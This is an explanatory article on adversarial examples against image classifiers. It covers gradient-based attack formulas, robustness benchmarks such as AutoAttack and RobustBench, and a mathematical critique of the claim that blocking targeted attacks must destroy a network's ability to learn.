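# Do adversarial vulnerability and learnable features share a common cause?

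## How a classifier learns and how an attacker steers it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. The input is usually an image. The original and the altered copy look the same to a person, but an image classifier (a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes) labels the original correctly and mislabels the copy. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered adversarial examples for deep neural networks and named them in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They also found that an image altered to fool one network often fools another trained on different images.

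Attackers usually find these alterations with calculus. During training, a computer works out how a small change to the numbers inside the classifier would change its error. An attacker does the same calculation for a small change to the picture. This resemblance has led some researchers to suspect that vulnerability and the ability to learn have a common cause, so that removing the vulnerability would damage the ability to learn. There is more than one version of this suspicion, and each needs different evidence.

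### Training a small classifier

Take a classifier that tells handwritten 3s from handwritten 7s, using images from MNIST, a standard collection of scanned digits. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, with values from 0 (no ink) to 1 (ink). The classifier holds one list of 784 weights for each class. To score an image x, it multiplies every pixel by the matching weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

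z₃ = w₃ · x + b₃ and z₇ = w₇ · x + b₇

These scores are the logits. They can be any real numbers, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p₃ = exp(z₃) / (exp(z₃) + exp(z₇))

and likewise for p₇. If an image gets z₃ = 2 and z₇ = 0, softmax gives 0.88 for "3" and 0.12 for "7". Only the gap between the logits counts. Multiplying both by ten leaves the decision as it was but pushes the probability of "3" almost to 1, a detail that causes trouble later when people try to measure robustness.

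Training needs a single number for how wrong the classifier is. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, J(x, y) = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the classifier gives to the label y. In the example, the loss is 0.13 for the label "3" and 2.13 for the label "7".

Gradient descent then adjusts the weights. The weight gradient is the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights, with the image held fixed. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the computer moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction and repeats this over thousands of labelled images. For softmax with cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is the probability of that class, minus 1 if the class is correct. For our image of a 3, this is −0.12 for z₃ and +0.12 for z₇. A step of gradient descent therefore raises the "3" weights and lowers the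 "7" weights wherever the image has ink, and the step shrinks as the predicted probability of the correct class approaches 1.

A deep network has many layers of weights before the logits, with nonlinear functions between the layers. Backpropagation carries the derivative back from the loss through each layer. The last stage (logits, softmax, loss) is the same as in the digit classifier, so that classifier is a fair place to start. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a classifier of this kind on 3s and 7s, and it got 1.6% of them wrong.

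### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

Let x be an image that the classifier correctly labels y. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ such that x + δ is still a valid image but the classifier's top class for it is not y. The size of δ must not exceed a limit ε, called the perturbation budget. What this budget allows depends on how size is measured, and three norms are common. L0 counts the pixels that change, L2 is the Euclidean length of the change, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. An L∞ budget therefore lets the attacker change every pixel value by at most ε.

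Much of the published work uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs (32 × 32 pixels, three colour values per pixel) in ten classes, and ImageNet, a far larger set. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, set the budgets that most people now use: 8/255 in L∞ or 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L∞ for ImageNet. Results under different norms are not directly comparable. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget.

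Researchers chose these budgets so that the true label should not change within them, and Croce and colleagues call robustness at this scale necessary but not sufficient. The budget can be larger for MNIST because its pixels are close to black or white. People can still read a digit after a change of 0.25 per pixel, about eight times the L∞ budget for CIFAR-10.

Budgets limit what the attacker can do to the image, but attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the network. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's weights and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Goodfellow and Papernot explain in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* that a black-box attacker can still train a substitute model on the labels the target returns, attack the substitute, and use the resulting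 images on the target, where they very often work too.

### The attack formulas

The input gradient is the derivative of the loss with respect to the pixels, with the weights held fixed. Goodfellow and colleagues built the simplest white-box attack from it, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction for each pixel, up or down, and every pixel then moves by the full ε. For small changes the loss is roughly linear in the pixels, so each pixel adds its derivative times its change to the loss. An L∞ limit applies to each pixel's change separately, so the attacker does best by moving every pixel the full ε. This is exactly optimal for the classifier of 3s and 7s, because its logits are linear in the pixels.

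Suppose the differences between the "3" weights and the "7" weights average 0.05 in size. With ε = 0.25, and ignoring the requirement that pixels stay between 0 and 1, the attack shifts the gap between the logits by 0.25 × 0.05 × 784 = 9.8. A lead of 2 for "3" becomes a deficit of 7.8, and the classifier gives "7" a probability above 99.9%. Noise of the same size with random signs would typically shift the gap by only about 0.35, because most of the changes cancel. The attack's many small changes all shift the gap in the same direction, so their total effect grows with the number of pixels. With the same ε, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of their real classifier from 1.6% to 99%.

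This attack is untargeted: it accepts any wrong label. A targeted attack aims at one label t that the attacker has chosen. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, give the one-step form:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, t))

The formula now uses the loss for the chosen label, as if t were the truth, and has a minus sign because the attacker wants that loss to fall. With only two classes, the two formulas produce the same step, since making "3" less likely makes "7" more likely. With many classes, the steps differ. An untargeted attack on ImageNet may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) gave this as the reason for aiming at the class that the network considers least likely, so that a dog might be labeled an airplane.

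One step relies on the loss being nearly linear all the way to the edge of the budget, which is a poor assumption for a deep network. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₖ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. For an L∞ budget, that means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. The word "descent" in the method's name is a little misleading, since the untargeted version increases the loss. The targeted version replaces y with t and the plus sign with a minus. Iteration makes the attack much more effective. On an ImageNet network, Kurakin and colleagues found error rates of roughly 63% to 69% under the fast gradient sign method, while repeated steps toward the least likely class caused misclassification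 more than 99% of the time.

To test how good the attack is in absolute terms, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were nearly equal. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher losses. The conjecture has held up fairly well for the networks they studied but fails badly for some others.

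### Robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can compute robust accuracy for a network of useful size, because with the usual norms the problem is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer. Researchers instead attack each test image and report the share that the classifier still labels correctly. This figure is an upper estimate, because a better attack might have succeeded where theirs failed, and a weak attack makes a defence look more robust than it is.

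Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed how much earlier evaluations had overstated robustness. They assembled AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and ran it on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers on defences. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one network, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in 8. One CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 89.48% of test images under an attack on the cross-entropy loss, but 0% under another attack in the set. The original paper had reported a robust accuracy of 31.4%.

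Part of the problem is that the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss is tiny when the classifier gives the correct class a probability very close to 1. If we multiply the logits of the digit classifier by 100, the lead of 2 becomes 200, the probability of "7" rounds to exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and the gradient vanishes. Every image still gets the same label, and the same perturbations would still fool the classifier, but an attacker who relies on this gradient can't find them. Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a real network, where dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make the attack work again.

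AutoAttack addresses the problem by combining four different attacks. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that set their own step size. They begin with steps of 2ε and halve them when progress slows. The first maximizes the cross-entropy loss. The second targets the nine most likely wrong classes in turn, and its loss divides the gap between two logits by another difference between logits, so rescaling the logits does not change it. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary between two classes. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method that tries random changes and uses no gradient. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

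AutoAttack uses the same settings for every network. This is much of its appeal, because defenders cannot tune the test and results from different papers can be compared. RobustBench adopted AutoAttack as its standard evaluation. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the RobustBench leaderboard at the 8/255 budget alone, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the benchmark's standard tool.

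Croce and Hein themselves offered AutoAttack as a minimum test. RobustBench accepts only networks that generally have non-zero input gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and run no optimisation loop while classifying, because AutoAttack is less reliable on other networks. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that perturbations at 8/255 are unrealistically strong and that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them. These objections matter more for defending a deployed system than for explaining why the perturbations exist.

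### Three versions of the question

The most literal version of the claim is that the attacker and the trainer use the same gradient. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes untargeted attacks as in effect "undoing training", and targeted attacks as lowering the loss on a false pair of image and label. Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, went further and concluded that a network cannot block targeted attacks without losing its ability to learn. If they are right, the link follows from calculus and should hold for any data.

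A second version puts the common cause in the data. Training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that predicts the label, including non-robust features, which are patterns so faint that a perturbation within the budget can reverse them. The attacker would then be exploiting the same patterns that made the classifier accurate. The digit classifier makes this plausible, because its most damaging perturbation looks unrelated to 3s or 7s to a person. On this view, vulnerability should depend on the dataset, and networks of quite different designs trained on the same data should share it.

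In the remaining version, the common cause is the kind of function that training finds. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers make networks behave almost linearly because such networks are easy to train, and that this near-linearity lets many tiny changes to an input add up to a large change in the output. If they are right, the same property makes networks both easy to train and fragile. A different architecture or training method could in principle produce a less fragile function from the same data.

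These versions are compatible, and some evidence fits more than one. For example, perturbations that fool one network often fool others. This would be expected if the networks had learned the same fragile patterns, but Goodfellow and colleagues took it as evidence for linearity.

### Three meanings of learnability

"Losing the ability to learn" is also ambiguous. It can mean that gradient descent no longer trains the network, because the weights stop moving or move without reducing the loss. It can mean that training still works but needs more data or a larger network. For example, Mądry and colleagues found that their networks needed significantly more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary images. Or it can mean that the finished network has lower clean accuracy. When Kurakin and colleagues used adversarial training (training on inputs perturbed to raise the current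 network's loss) with one-step attacks on ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 78.4% to 77.6%.

Katzir and Elovici's conclusion concerns whether a network can be trained at all, so a modest loss of clean accuracy would not support it. If a network needs twice the parameters and ends up a few points less accurate, gradient descent has still trained it.

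## What the training gradient and the attack gradient share

Training a network and attacking it both use backpropagation. Training computes derivatives with respect to the weights, while an attack continues the calculation back to the pixels. The two share nearly all of the calculation, but the last multiplication differs, and it can make one gradient vanish while the other stays large. This matters for Katzir and Elovici's claim that targeted attacks use the same gradient that trains the network.

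### One backward pass

Suppose the loss is the cross-entropy for a label t, and write y for a list of zeros with a 1 in position t. Then

J = −log p_t = −z_t + log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The derivative of the second term with respect to zᵢ is pᵢ, and the first term subtracts 1 when i is the label, so the error signal at the logits is p − y, as in the digit classifier. Katzir and Elovici note that this holds for any architecture, because it depends only on softmax and the cross-entropy loss.

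Backpropagation turns p − y into an error signal for each earlier layer. Suppose the first layer is fully connected, so every unit receives every pixel. It computes a = Wx + b, where W has one row of weights per unit and b holds the constants (the biases). Let d be the error signal at this layer, the derivative of the loss with respect to a. A linear classifier has no further layers, so a is the list of logits and d is p − y.

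A small increase in the weight Wᵢⱼ raises aᵢ by xⱼ times as much, so the derivative for that weight is dᵢxⱼ. A small increase in the pixel xⱼ raises every aᵢ by Wᵢⱼ times as much, so the derivative for that pixel is the sum of Wᵢⱼdᵢ over all the units. In matrix form:

weight gradient = d xᵀ

input gradient = Wᵀ d

Everything between the loss and the first layer goes into d, which appears in both formulas. The rest differs:

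| | Training step | Targeted attack step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What multiplies d | the image x | the weights W |
| What changes | the weights | the image |
| Label used in d | the label in the training set | the attacker's chosen label |
| Examples | average over a batch | usually one image |

The error signal depends heavily on the label. For the digit classifier's image of a 3, the error signal in training was (−0.12, +0.12). An attacker who wants the classifier to output "7" uses 7 as the label, which gives an error signal of (+0.88, −0.88), more than seven times as large. Training would produce the same signal only if someone had mislabelled the image as a 7. An untargeted attack, however, uses the correct label, as training does.

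### A worked example

The example below, the implication that follows it, and the limits on both come from algebra done for this report, not from published work. The ratio bound further on has been published.

A linear classifier with two inputs, two classes, no biases and the identity matrix as W has logits equal to its inputs. For x = (1, 2), the logits are (1, 2) and softmax gives p = (0.269, 0.731). If the label is class 1, then y = (1, 0) and d = p − y = (−0.731, +0.731). So far, the calculation is the same whether class 1 is the true label of a training image or the target of an attack.

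The weight gradient d xᵀ has the rows (−0.731, −1.462) and (0.731, 1.462). A training step of size 0.1 changes the rows of W to (1.073, 0.146) and (−0.073, 0.854). The logits for x become (1.366, 1.634), a change of about (+0.366, −0.366).

The input gradient Wᵀd equals d, since W is the identity. An attack step of size 0.1 moves x to (1.073, 1.927), which changes the logits by about (+0.073, −0.073).

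Both steps move the logits in the same direction, but the weight step moves them five times as far. The factor of five is the squared length of x, 1² + 2². The length is squared because the weight gradient contains x and the updated weights then multiply x again. The effect of an input step likewise involves W twice, once in the gradient and once when the layer multiplies the new input by W.

If we multiply W by 0.01, the logits shrink to (0.01, 0.02), the probabilities become nearly equal, and d becomes (−0.503, +0.503). The weight gradient is still about two-thirds of its former size, and a training step of 0.1 changes the logits by (+0.251, −0.251), enough to make class 1 the prediction. But the input gradient falls to (−0.005, +0.005), so an attack step of 0.1 changes each logit by only about 0.000005, which is 1/50,000 of the change from the training step.

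The second classifier trains well with almost no input gradient, but it is no harder to fool. It still picks the class with the larger input, so the attacker still needs to raise the first input and lower the second by slightly more than 0.5 each. The fast gradient sign method would find this perturbation just as easily, because it uses only the sign of the gradient, not its size.

### A nonzero input gradient implies a nonzero weight gradient

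For a single image that is not all zeros, with a fully connected first layer, a nonzero input gradient implies a nonzero weight gradient. If Wᵀd is not zero, then d cannot be zero. Some entry of d and some entry of x are then both nonzero, and their product is an entry of the weight gradient. (If the layer has biases, the all-zero image is no exception, because the gradient for the biases is d itself.)

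The input gradient can be zero when the weight gradient is not. If all the weights of a linear classifier start at zero, the input gradient is zero on every image, but the weight gradient is not, because d xᵀ does not contain W. Gradient descent still trains the classifier without difficulty. The input gradient is also zero if both classes have the same nonzero weights, because the two entries of d cancel. The first training step then makes the weights differ.

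The reverse does hold if the rows of W are linearly independent, because then their weighted sum is zero only when every coefficient is zero. The classifier of 3s and 7s, with its two rows of 784 weights, normally meets this condition, but a first layer with more units than pixels cannot. Even when the condition holds, the input gradient can be as small as in the example with 0.01.

Any argument that removing the input gradient must stop training needs this reverse implication, which is the one that can fail.

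The true direction also has limits, because training averages weight gradients over a batch, and those of different images can cancel. Suppose the batch contains the input (1, 1) twice, once with each label, and W is again the identity. The probabilities are (0.5, 0.5), and the two error signals are (−0.5, +0.5) and (+0.5, −0.5). The average weight gradient is zero, so training stops, although each copy has a nonzero input gradient. Similarly, whenever training settles with some loss remaining, the average weight gradient is close to zero, but the weight gradients of individual images generally aren't, and an attacker works on individual images.

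Convolutional layers, which most image classifiers use, apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so the gradient for a shared weight is a sum over positions. On a uniformly grey image, every position away from the edges contains the same pixels. If the error signals at those positions add up to zero, so do their contributions to the weight gradient, even though the derivatives for individual pixels can be nonzero. The first layer may then learn nothing from the image, though the network can still learn from it because the last layer still receives p − y.

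This analysis concerns very small steps. The changes in the logits are exact in the linear example, but in a deep network d changes as soon as the weights or the image change.

### How large the input gradient can be

The same formulas limit the size of one gradient relative to the other. The spectral norm ‖W‖₂ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector, and Wᵀ has the same spectral norm, so the length of Wᵀd is at most ‖W‖₂ times the length of d. The length of the weight gradient, with all its entries treated as one long vector, is exactly the length of d times the length of x. Dividing one by the other gives

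‖input gradient‖ / ‖weight gradient‖ ≤ ‖W‖₂ / ‖x‖

In the worked example, the bound is 1/√5, or about 0.45, and the ratio equals the bound because the identity scales every vector by the same factor. When the weights are multiplied by 0.01, both are about 0.0045.

This ratio depends on the units of the input. Storing pixels as numbers from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, and dividing the first-layer weights by 255 to compensate, leaves the classifier unchanged but reduces the ratio by a factor of 255², or 65,025. The relative size of the two gradients in one network is therefore a poor measure of how easy that network is to attack. Comparisons between networks with the same input format are more useful.

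The bound also uses Euclidean length, but an L∞ attacker's gain depends on the sum of the absolute values of the input gradient's entries. With n pixels, that sum can be up to √n times the Euclidean length, or 28 times for a 784-pixel image of a digit.

There is also a version of the relation that does not require small steps. For any perturbation δ of the image, whatever its size, we can leave the image alone and change the weights instead:

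(W + Δ)x = W(x + δ), where Δ = Wδxᵀ / ‖x‖²

In the identity example, δ = (0.5, −0.5) makes both logits 1.5. Adding (0.1, 0.2) to the first row of W and (−0.1, −0.2) to the second does the same for the original image. Thus, for every adversarial perturbation of an image, some change to the first-layer weights has the same effect on that image's logits, though it generally affects other images differently.

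*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) builds on this correspondence and proposes that changes to the weights can also be matched by changes to the input. This requires conditions on the weights. For example, if W is zero, no change to the image can have the same effect as a change to W.

### Ma and Ying on flat minima

Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, used the ratio bound to connect training with robustness. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method of training on small random batches, tends to find networks that work well on new data. Many researchers had linked this to flat minima, where the training loss is low and stays low if the weights change slightly. Ma and Ying wanted to explain why flatness in the weights should matter for inputs the network has never seen.

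Ma and Ying considered networks with a single output f that fit the training data exactly, under the squared-error loss. The error on each training example is then zero, so the gradients of the loss with respect to the weights and the input are also zero. They therefore worked with the gradients of f itself, which need not be zero. The ratio bound holds for these gradients too, because f can replace the loss in the derivation.

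They measured flatness by the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each weight. A larger trace means a sharper minimum, so "sharpness" is the clearer name for it. When the network fits the data exactly, the sharpness equals the average squared length of the weight gradient of f over the training set. Combining this with the ratio bound gives

average ‖∇ₓ f‖² ≤ (‖W‖₂² / smallest ‖x‖²) × sharpness

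where the smallest ‖x‖ is the length of the shortest training input. If the minimum is flat and the first-layer weights are not too large, then small changes to a training image can change the output only slightly.

The remaining step was to show that SGD tends to settle in flat minima. When gradient descent runs in a valley with curvature h, using a step size η, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh. If h is greater than 2/η, every step overshoots and lands farther from the bottom than it started, so training can't settle there. Ma and Ying extended this analysis to SGD. At a minimum where SGD is stable in their sense, the squared derivative of f with respect to any single weight, averaged over the training set, is at most 2/η. They derived similar limits on higher powers of the derivatives, and these limits also tighten as the batch gets smaller.

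These guarantees can be very loose. With a step size of 0.1, adding up the limit of 2/η over a million weights allows a sharpness of 20 million. The experiments are therefore more persuasive than the size of the bound. Ma and Ying trained a fully connected network on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and VGG-11, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Across many trained networks, they found a strong correlation between the average sizes of the two gradients of f. Large steps and small batches tended to make both gradients small.

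Ma and Ying say the ratio bound covers convolutional networks. A convolution does have the required form if we write it as one large matrix and treat its repeated entries as separate weights. But training updates shared weights, and the bound does not carry over to them because the gradient of each shared weight is a sum whose terms can cancel. The correlation for VGG-11 is therefore an empirical finding that goes somewhat beyond the proof.

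Ma and Ying's networks had already fitted their data, so a small weight gradient of f indicated a flat minimum rather than a failure to learn. Training settings that limit the weight gradient therefore need not make learning worse, though we might expect them to if learning and vulnerability simply rose and fell together. Their theorem gives some reason to think that ordinary training limits the input gradient, but it doesn't guarantee that the gradient will be small enough to stop an attacker.

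### The trouble with first-layer weights

The factor ‖W‖₂ in the bound is a problem for networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Multiplying the first layer's weights and biases by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten doesn't change the output for any image, so the input gradient and the adversarial examples also stay the same. But the first layer's weight gradient shrinks to a tenth of its size and the next layer's grows tenfold, so the sharpness can change even though the function hasn't.

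Ma and Ying replied that SGD does not normally reach such lopsided solutions, because training approximately preserves the balance between neighbouring layers. In their fully connected network, the norm of the first-layer weights rose from 1.03 to 2.26 in the first 20,000 steps, then only to 2.27 by step 50,000.

Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, removes the ambiguity by treating all weight settings related by such rescalings as a single point and measuring flatness there. The bound on the input gradient still holds, with an extra constant that depends on which setting is chosen to represent each group. Under a stronger assumption about the stability of SGD, Miyagawa also proves that the new sharpness is at most 2B/η, where B is the batch size and η is the step size. This limit doesn't depend on the number of weights, and it equals 400 for a batch of 20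 and a step size of 0.1. The experiment used a network with ten hidden units and 25 training examples, so it checks the formula but provides little evidence about image classifiers.

The same factor can also disrupt the correlation the bound is meant to explain. Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, extended the relation to networks with several outputs and measured the largest change in output per unit change in input. This sensitivity correlated positively with sharpness but, in some experiments, negatively with the full bound, so the factor involving W and x must have been responsible. A version that adds up sensitivity to every layer's inputs correlated positively with its own bound in every experiment.

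Chen and colleagues also warn against applying the argument directly to cross-entropy, the loss most classifiers use. Large weights can make a network so confident that this loss looks flat, just as scaling up the logits makes the input gradient vanish. When they examined 181 vision transformers trained with cross-entropy, they computed the sharpness with squared error instead and normalized the measurements for the size of the weights. They then found the expected correlation.

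### Later uses of the relation

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) applies similar reasoning to attributions, which explain a network's output by showing how much each pixel contributed. Many attribution methods use the input gradient, so an attacker can distort the explanation with a small perturbation that changes this gradient. The paper proves that SGD's tendency to limit the weight gradients also limits how sharply the input gradient can change. This is useful because penalizing the curvature directly often makes training four times slower.

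*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Sule, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the argument to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. Their training loss compares the cleaned-up image with the original, so the original affects the loss directly as well as through the first layer. The bound on the input gradient therefore needs an extra term proportional to the loss, which allows a nonzero input gradient even when the weight gradient is zero. The one-way implication is guaranteed only if the input affects the loss through the first layer alone, as in the classifiers above.

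Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025) used the input gradient to choose training data in *The Easy Path to Robustness*. For each training image, they averaged the gradient's length over the course of training. Images that the network learned early soon had small input gradients, while unusual or ambiguous images kept large ones for much longer. The shared error signal, p − y, would explain at least part of this, since it shrinks as the network learns an image and both gradients shrink with it.

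Ramesh and colleagues then trained new networks on only the images with the smallest averages. On CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, they kept 60% of the images. The resulting network correctly classified 31.9% of test images under attack, compared with 24.5% for a network trained on a random 60%. Clean accuracy was slightly lower, at 72.0% compared with 73.8%. The attack could change each pixel by at most 8/2550, a tenth of the usual limit, so this test doesn't cover most of the vulnerability that other researchers measure.

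## The argument that blocking targeted attacks destroys learning

Katzir and Elovici studied defensive distillation, a 2015 defence that stopped some attacks but not others. They traced the difference to the error signal at the logits, and used that signal to argue for a limit on all defences. Their observations hold up well, but they do not imply that limit.

### How defensive distillation works

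Distillation began as a way to make networks smaller. A large network computes a list of class probabilities for every training image, and a small network trains on these lists instead of the ordinary labels. The probabilities contain information that the labels lack, for example that a particular 7 looks a little like a 1. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues turned the method into a defence in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). They gave both networks the same architecture and hoped the second would learn a smoother function, whose output changed less when the image changed.

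Their softmax divides every logit by a constant T, the temperature:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ / T)

A high temperature evens out the probabilities. For the digit classifier, logits of 2 and 0 give "3" a probability of 0.88 at T = 1 but only 0.52 at T = 30.

The defender trains a network at a high temperature and uses it, at the same temperature, to compute probabilities for the training images. The defender then trains a second network on those probabilities, again at the high temperature, and sets its temperature to 1 before using it.

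This last change makes the network's probabilities much more extreme. At T = 30, a network needs a gap of 60 between its logits to give "3" a probability of 0.88, so training pushes the gap up. At T = 1, the same gap leaves "7" with a probability below 10⁻²⁶. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the absolute values of the logits in MNIST networks added up to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100.

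Early tests made defensive distillation look very strong. Papernot and colleagues tested it against the targeted saliency-map attack, which changes a few pixels at a time, choosing those that most favour the target class. Distillation cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. They also reported that distillation could shrink the gradients an attacker relies on by a factor of 10³⁰. Papernot and McDaniel later tested the untargeted fast gradient sign method in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016). With ε = 0.3, it fooled an ordinary MNIST network on 88.03% of images and a network distilled at T = 100 on fewer than 1.5%.

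### The two-class experiment

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, found the gap in this defence while comparing it with one of their own. They distilled networks at T = 50. On MNIST and on notMNIST, a set of images of letters, the untargeted gradient was usually zero, so the attack usually left the images unchanged. When they tried the targeted version of the same one-step attack, often with the next digit up as the target, the gradients did not vanish, and the distilled networks were about as vulnerable as the others.

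To explain this difference, Katzir and Elovici trained a small convolutional network to tell apart two randomly chosen MNIST digits. Each image then had only two logits, so they could plot it as a point and watch an attack move it. On the ordinary network, the untargeted sign attack pushed most of the test images of one class across the line where the two logits are equal.

They repeated the experiment on a network distilled at T = 30. Its logits were roughly 15 times larger, and the untargeted sign attack left most images on the correct side of the line. The repeated version of that attack and the saliency-map attack failed too. But the targeted sign attack, its repeated version, and a more elaborate attack by Carlini and Wagner all succeeded.

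This result corrected a common belief that only a sophisticated attack could defeat distillation. It also surprised Katzir and Elovici, who had assumed that targeted and untargeted attacks do not differ in practice when there are two classes.

In a side experiment, a single network was trained on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, which was then set to 1. This network matched the full two-network procedure in accuracy and resistance to attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The first network's probabilities therefore seem to contribute little, and the protection probably comes from the enlarged logits.

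### From the logits to an "impossible tradeoff"

Katzir and Elovici's explanation starts from the error signal p − y. An untargeted attack uses the true label, so the entry for the true class is p_true − 1. As the temperature used in training rises, p_true approaches 1 for any correctly classified image, and this entry approaches 0. A targeted attack uses the target as the label, so the entry for the target class is p_target − 1, which approaches −1 because p_target approaches 0. Katzir and Elovici concluded that distillation can protect a network completely from untargeted attacks but is inherently unsuitable against targeted ones.

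The saliency-map attack doesn't fit this pattern, since it is targeted and distillation blocks it. Katzir and Elovici treated it as a hybrid because each step searches for one pixel that makes the true class less likely and another that makes the target more likely. They argued that distillation removes the gradient needed for the first search, so the attack can't complete a pair and stops.

They then moved from distillation to defences in general, starting from three facts about training. The order of a network's classes is arbitrary. The loss is zero when the prediction is correct and grows with the error. Gradient descent needs a large gradient when the error is large, or training from random weights would take too long.

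If someone swaps the labels of two classes and starts to retrain the network, the new labels disagree with the network's current predictions, so the loss and its gradient are large. A targeted attack also computes the loss for a label that disagrees with the prediction, and it gets a large gradient for the same reason. Katzir and Elovici inferred that targeted attacks use the same gradient that makes training possible, and that blocking them would therefore destroy the network's ability to learn. They called this an "impossible tradeoff".

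Katzir and Elovici kept the same conclusion in the IEEE journal version, *Gradients Cannot Be Tamed* (2021). Searches by title turn up no published reply to either version.

### Two attacks with the same direction

With two classes, we can check the explanation exactly. Let q be the probability of the true class, and list the true class first. An untargeted attack raises the loss for the true label, so it tries to move the logits in the direction

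(q − 1, 1 − q) = (1 − q) × (−1, +1)

A targeted attack lowers the loss for the other label. Its error signal is (q, −q), and the minus sign in the attack formula turns this into

(−q, q) = q × (−1, +1)

Both attacks lower the true logit and raise the other one by the same amount. They differ only in size, 1 − q against q, and the ratio between the sizes is the exponential of the gap between the logits:

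| Gap between logits | Size of untargeted step, 1 − q | Size of targeted step, q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.99995 |
| 150 | 7 × 10⁻⁶⁶ | 1 to 65 decimal places |

The sign attack discards the size of the gradient, so in exact arithmetic the targeted and untargeted versions would produce the same perturbed image at every gap in the table. Katzir and Elovici's original assumption, which they gave up after their experiment, was mathematically correct.

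Computers, however, usually run networks in 32-bit arithmetic, in which the smallest positive number is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. If an ordinary network has a gap of 10 and distillation makes the logits 15 times larger, the gap becomes 150. The untargeted signal is then 7 × 10⁻⁶⁶, which the computer rounds to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the attack leaves the image unchanged. The targeted signal is close to 1, so it is not rounded to zero.

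The signal disappears in two stages. When the gap passes about 17, q rounds to exactly 1 and the entry for the true class becomes zero. The entry for the other class stays nonzero until the gap reaches roughly 100. Gaps vary from image to image, which may be why distillation blocked the untargeted attack on most images but not all.

An attacker can recover the signal by dividing the logits by a constant, as Croce and Hein did. Dividing by 15 brings the gap back to 10 and the signal back to 0.000045, which is easy to store. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic, which can hold numbers far smaller than 7 × 10⁻⁶⁶, should also help.

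Rescaling the logits leaves every adversarial example in place, as *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) points out. In the digit classifier, the differences between the weights added up to 0.05 × 784 = 39.2, so closing a gap of 2 takes a change of 2/39.2 = 0.051 per pixel. If the logits are 15 times larger, the gap is 30 and the differences add up to 588, so the attacker still needs a change of 30/588 = 0.051 per pixel.

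The limits of 0 and −1 therefore don't establish the conclusion Katzir and Elovici drew from them. A quantity that approaches 0 as the temperature rises is still positive at any particular temperature, which is enough for a sign attack. They knew that the gradient becomes too small for a 32-bit number to represent, but they treated this as genuine protection against untargeted attacks.

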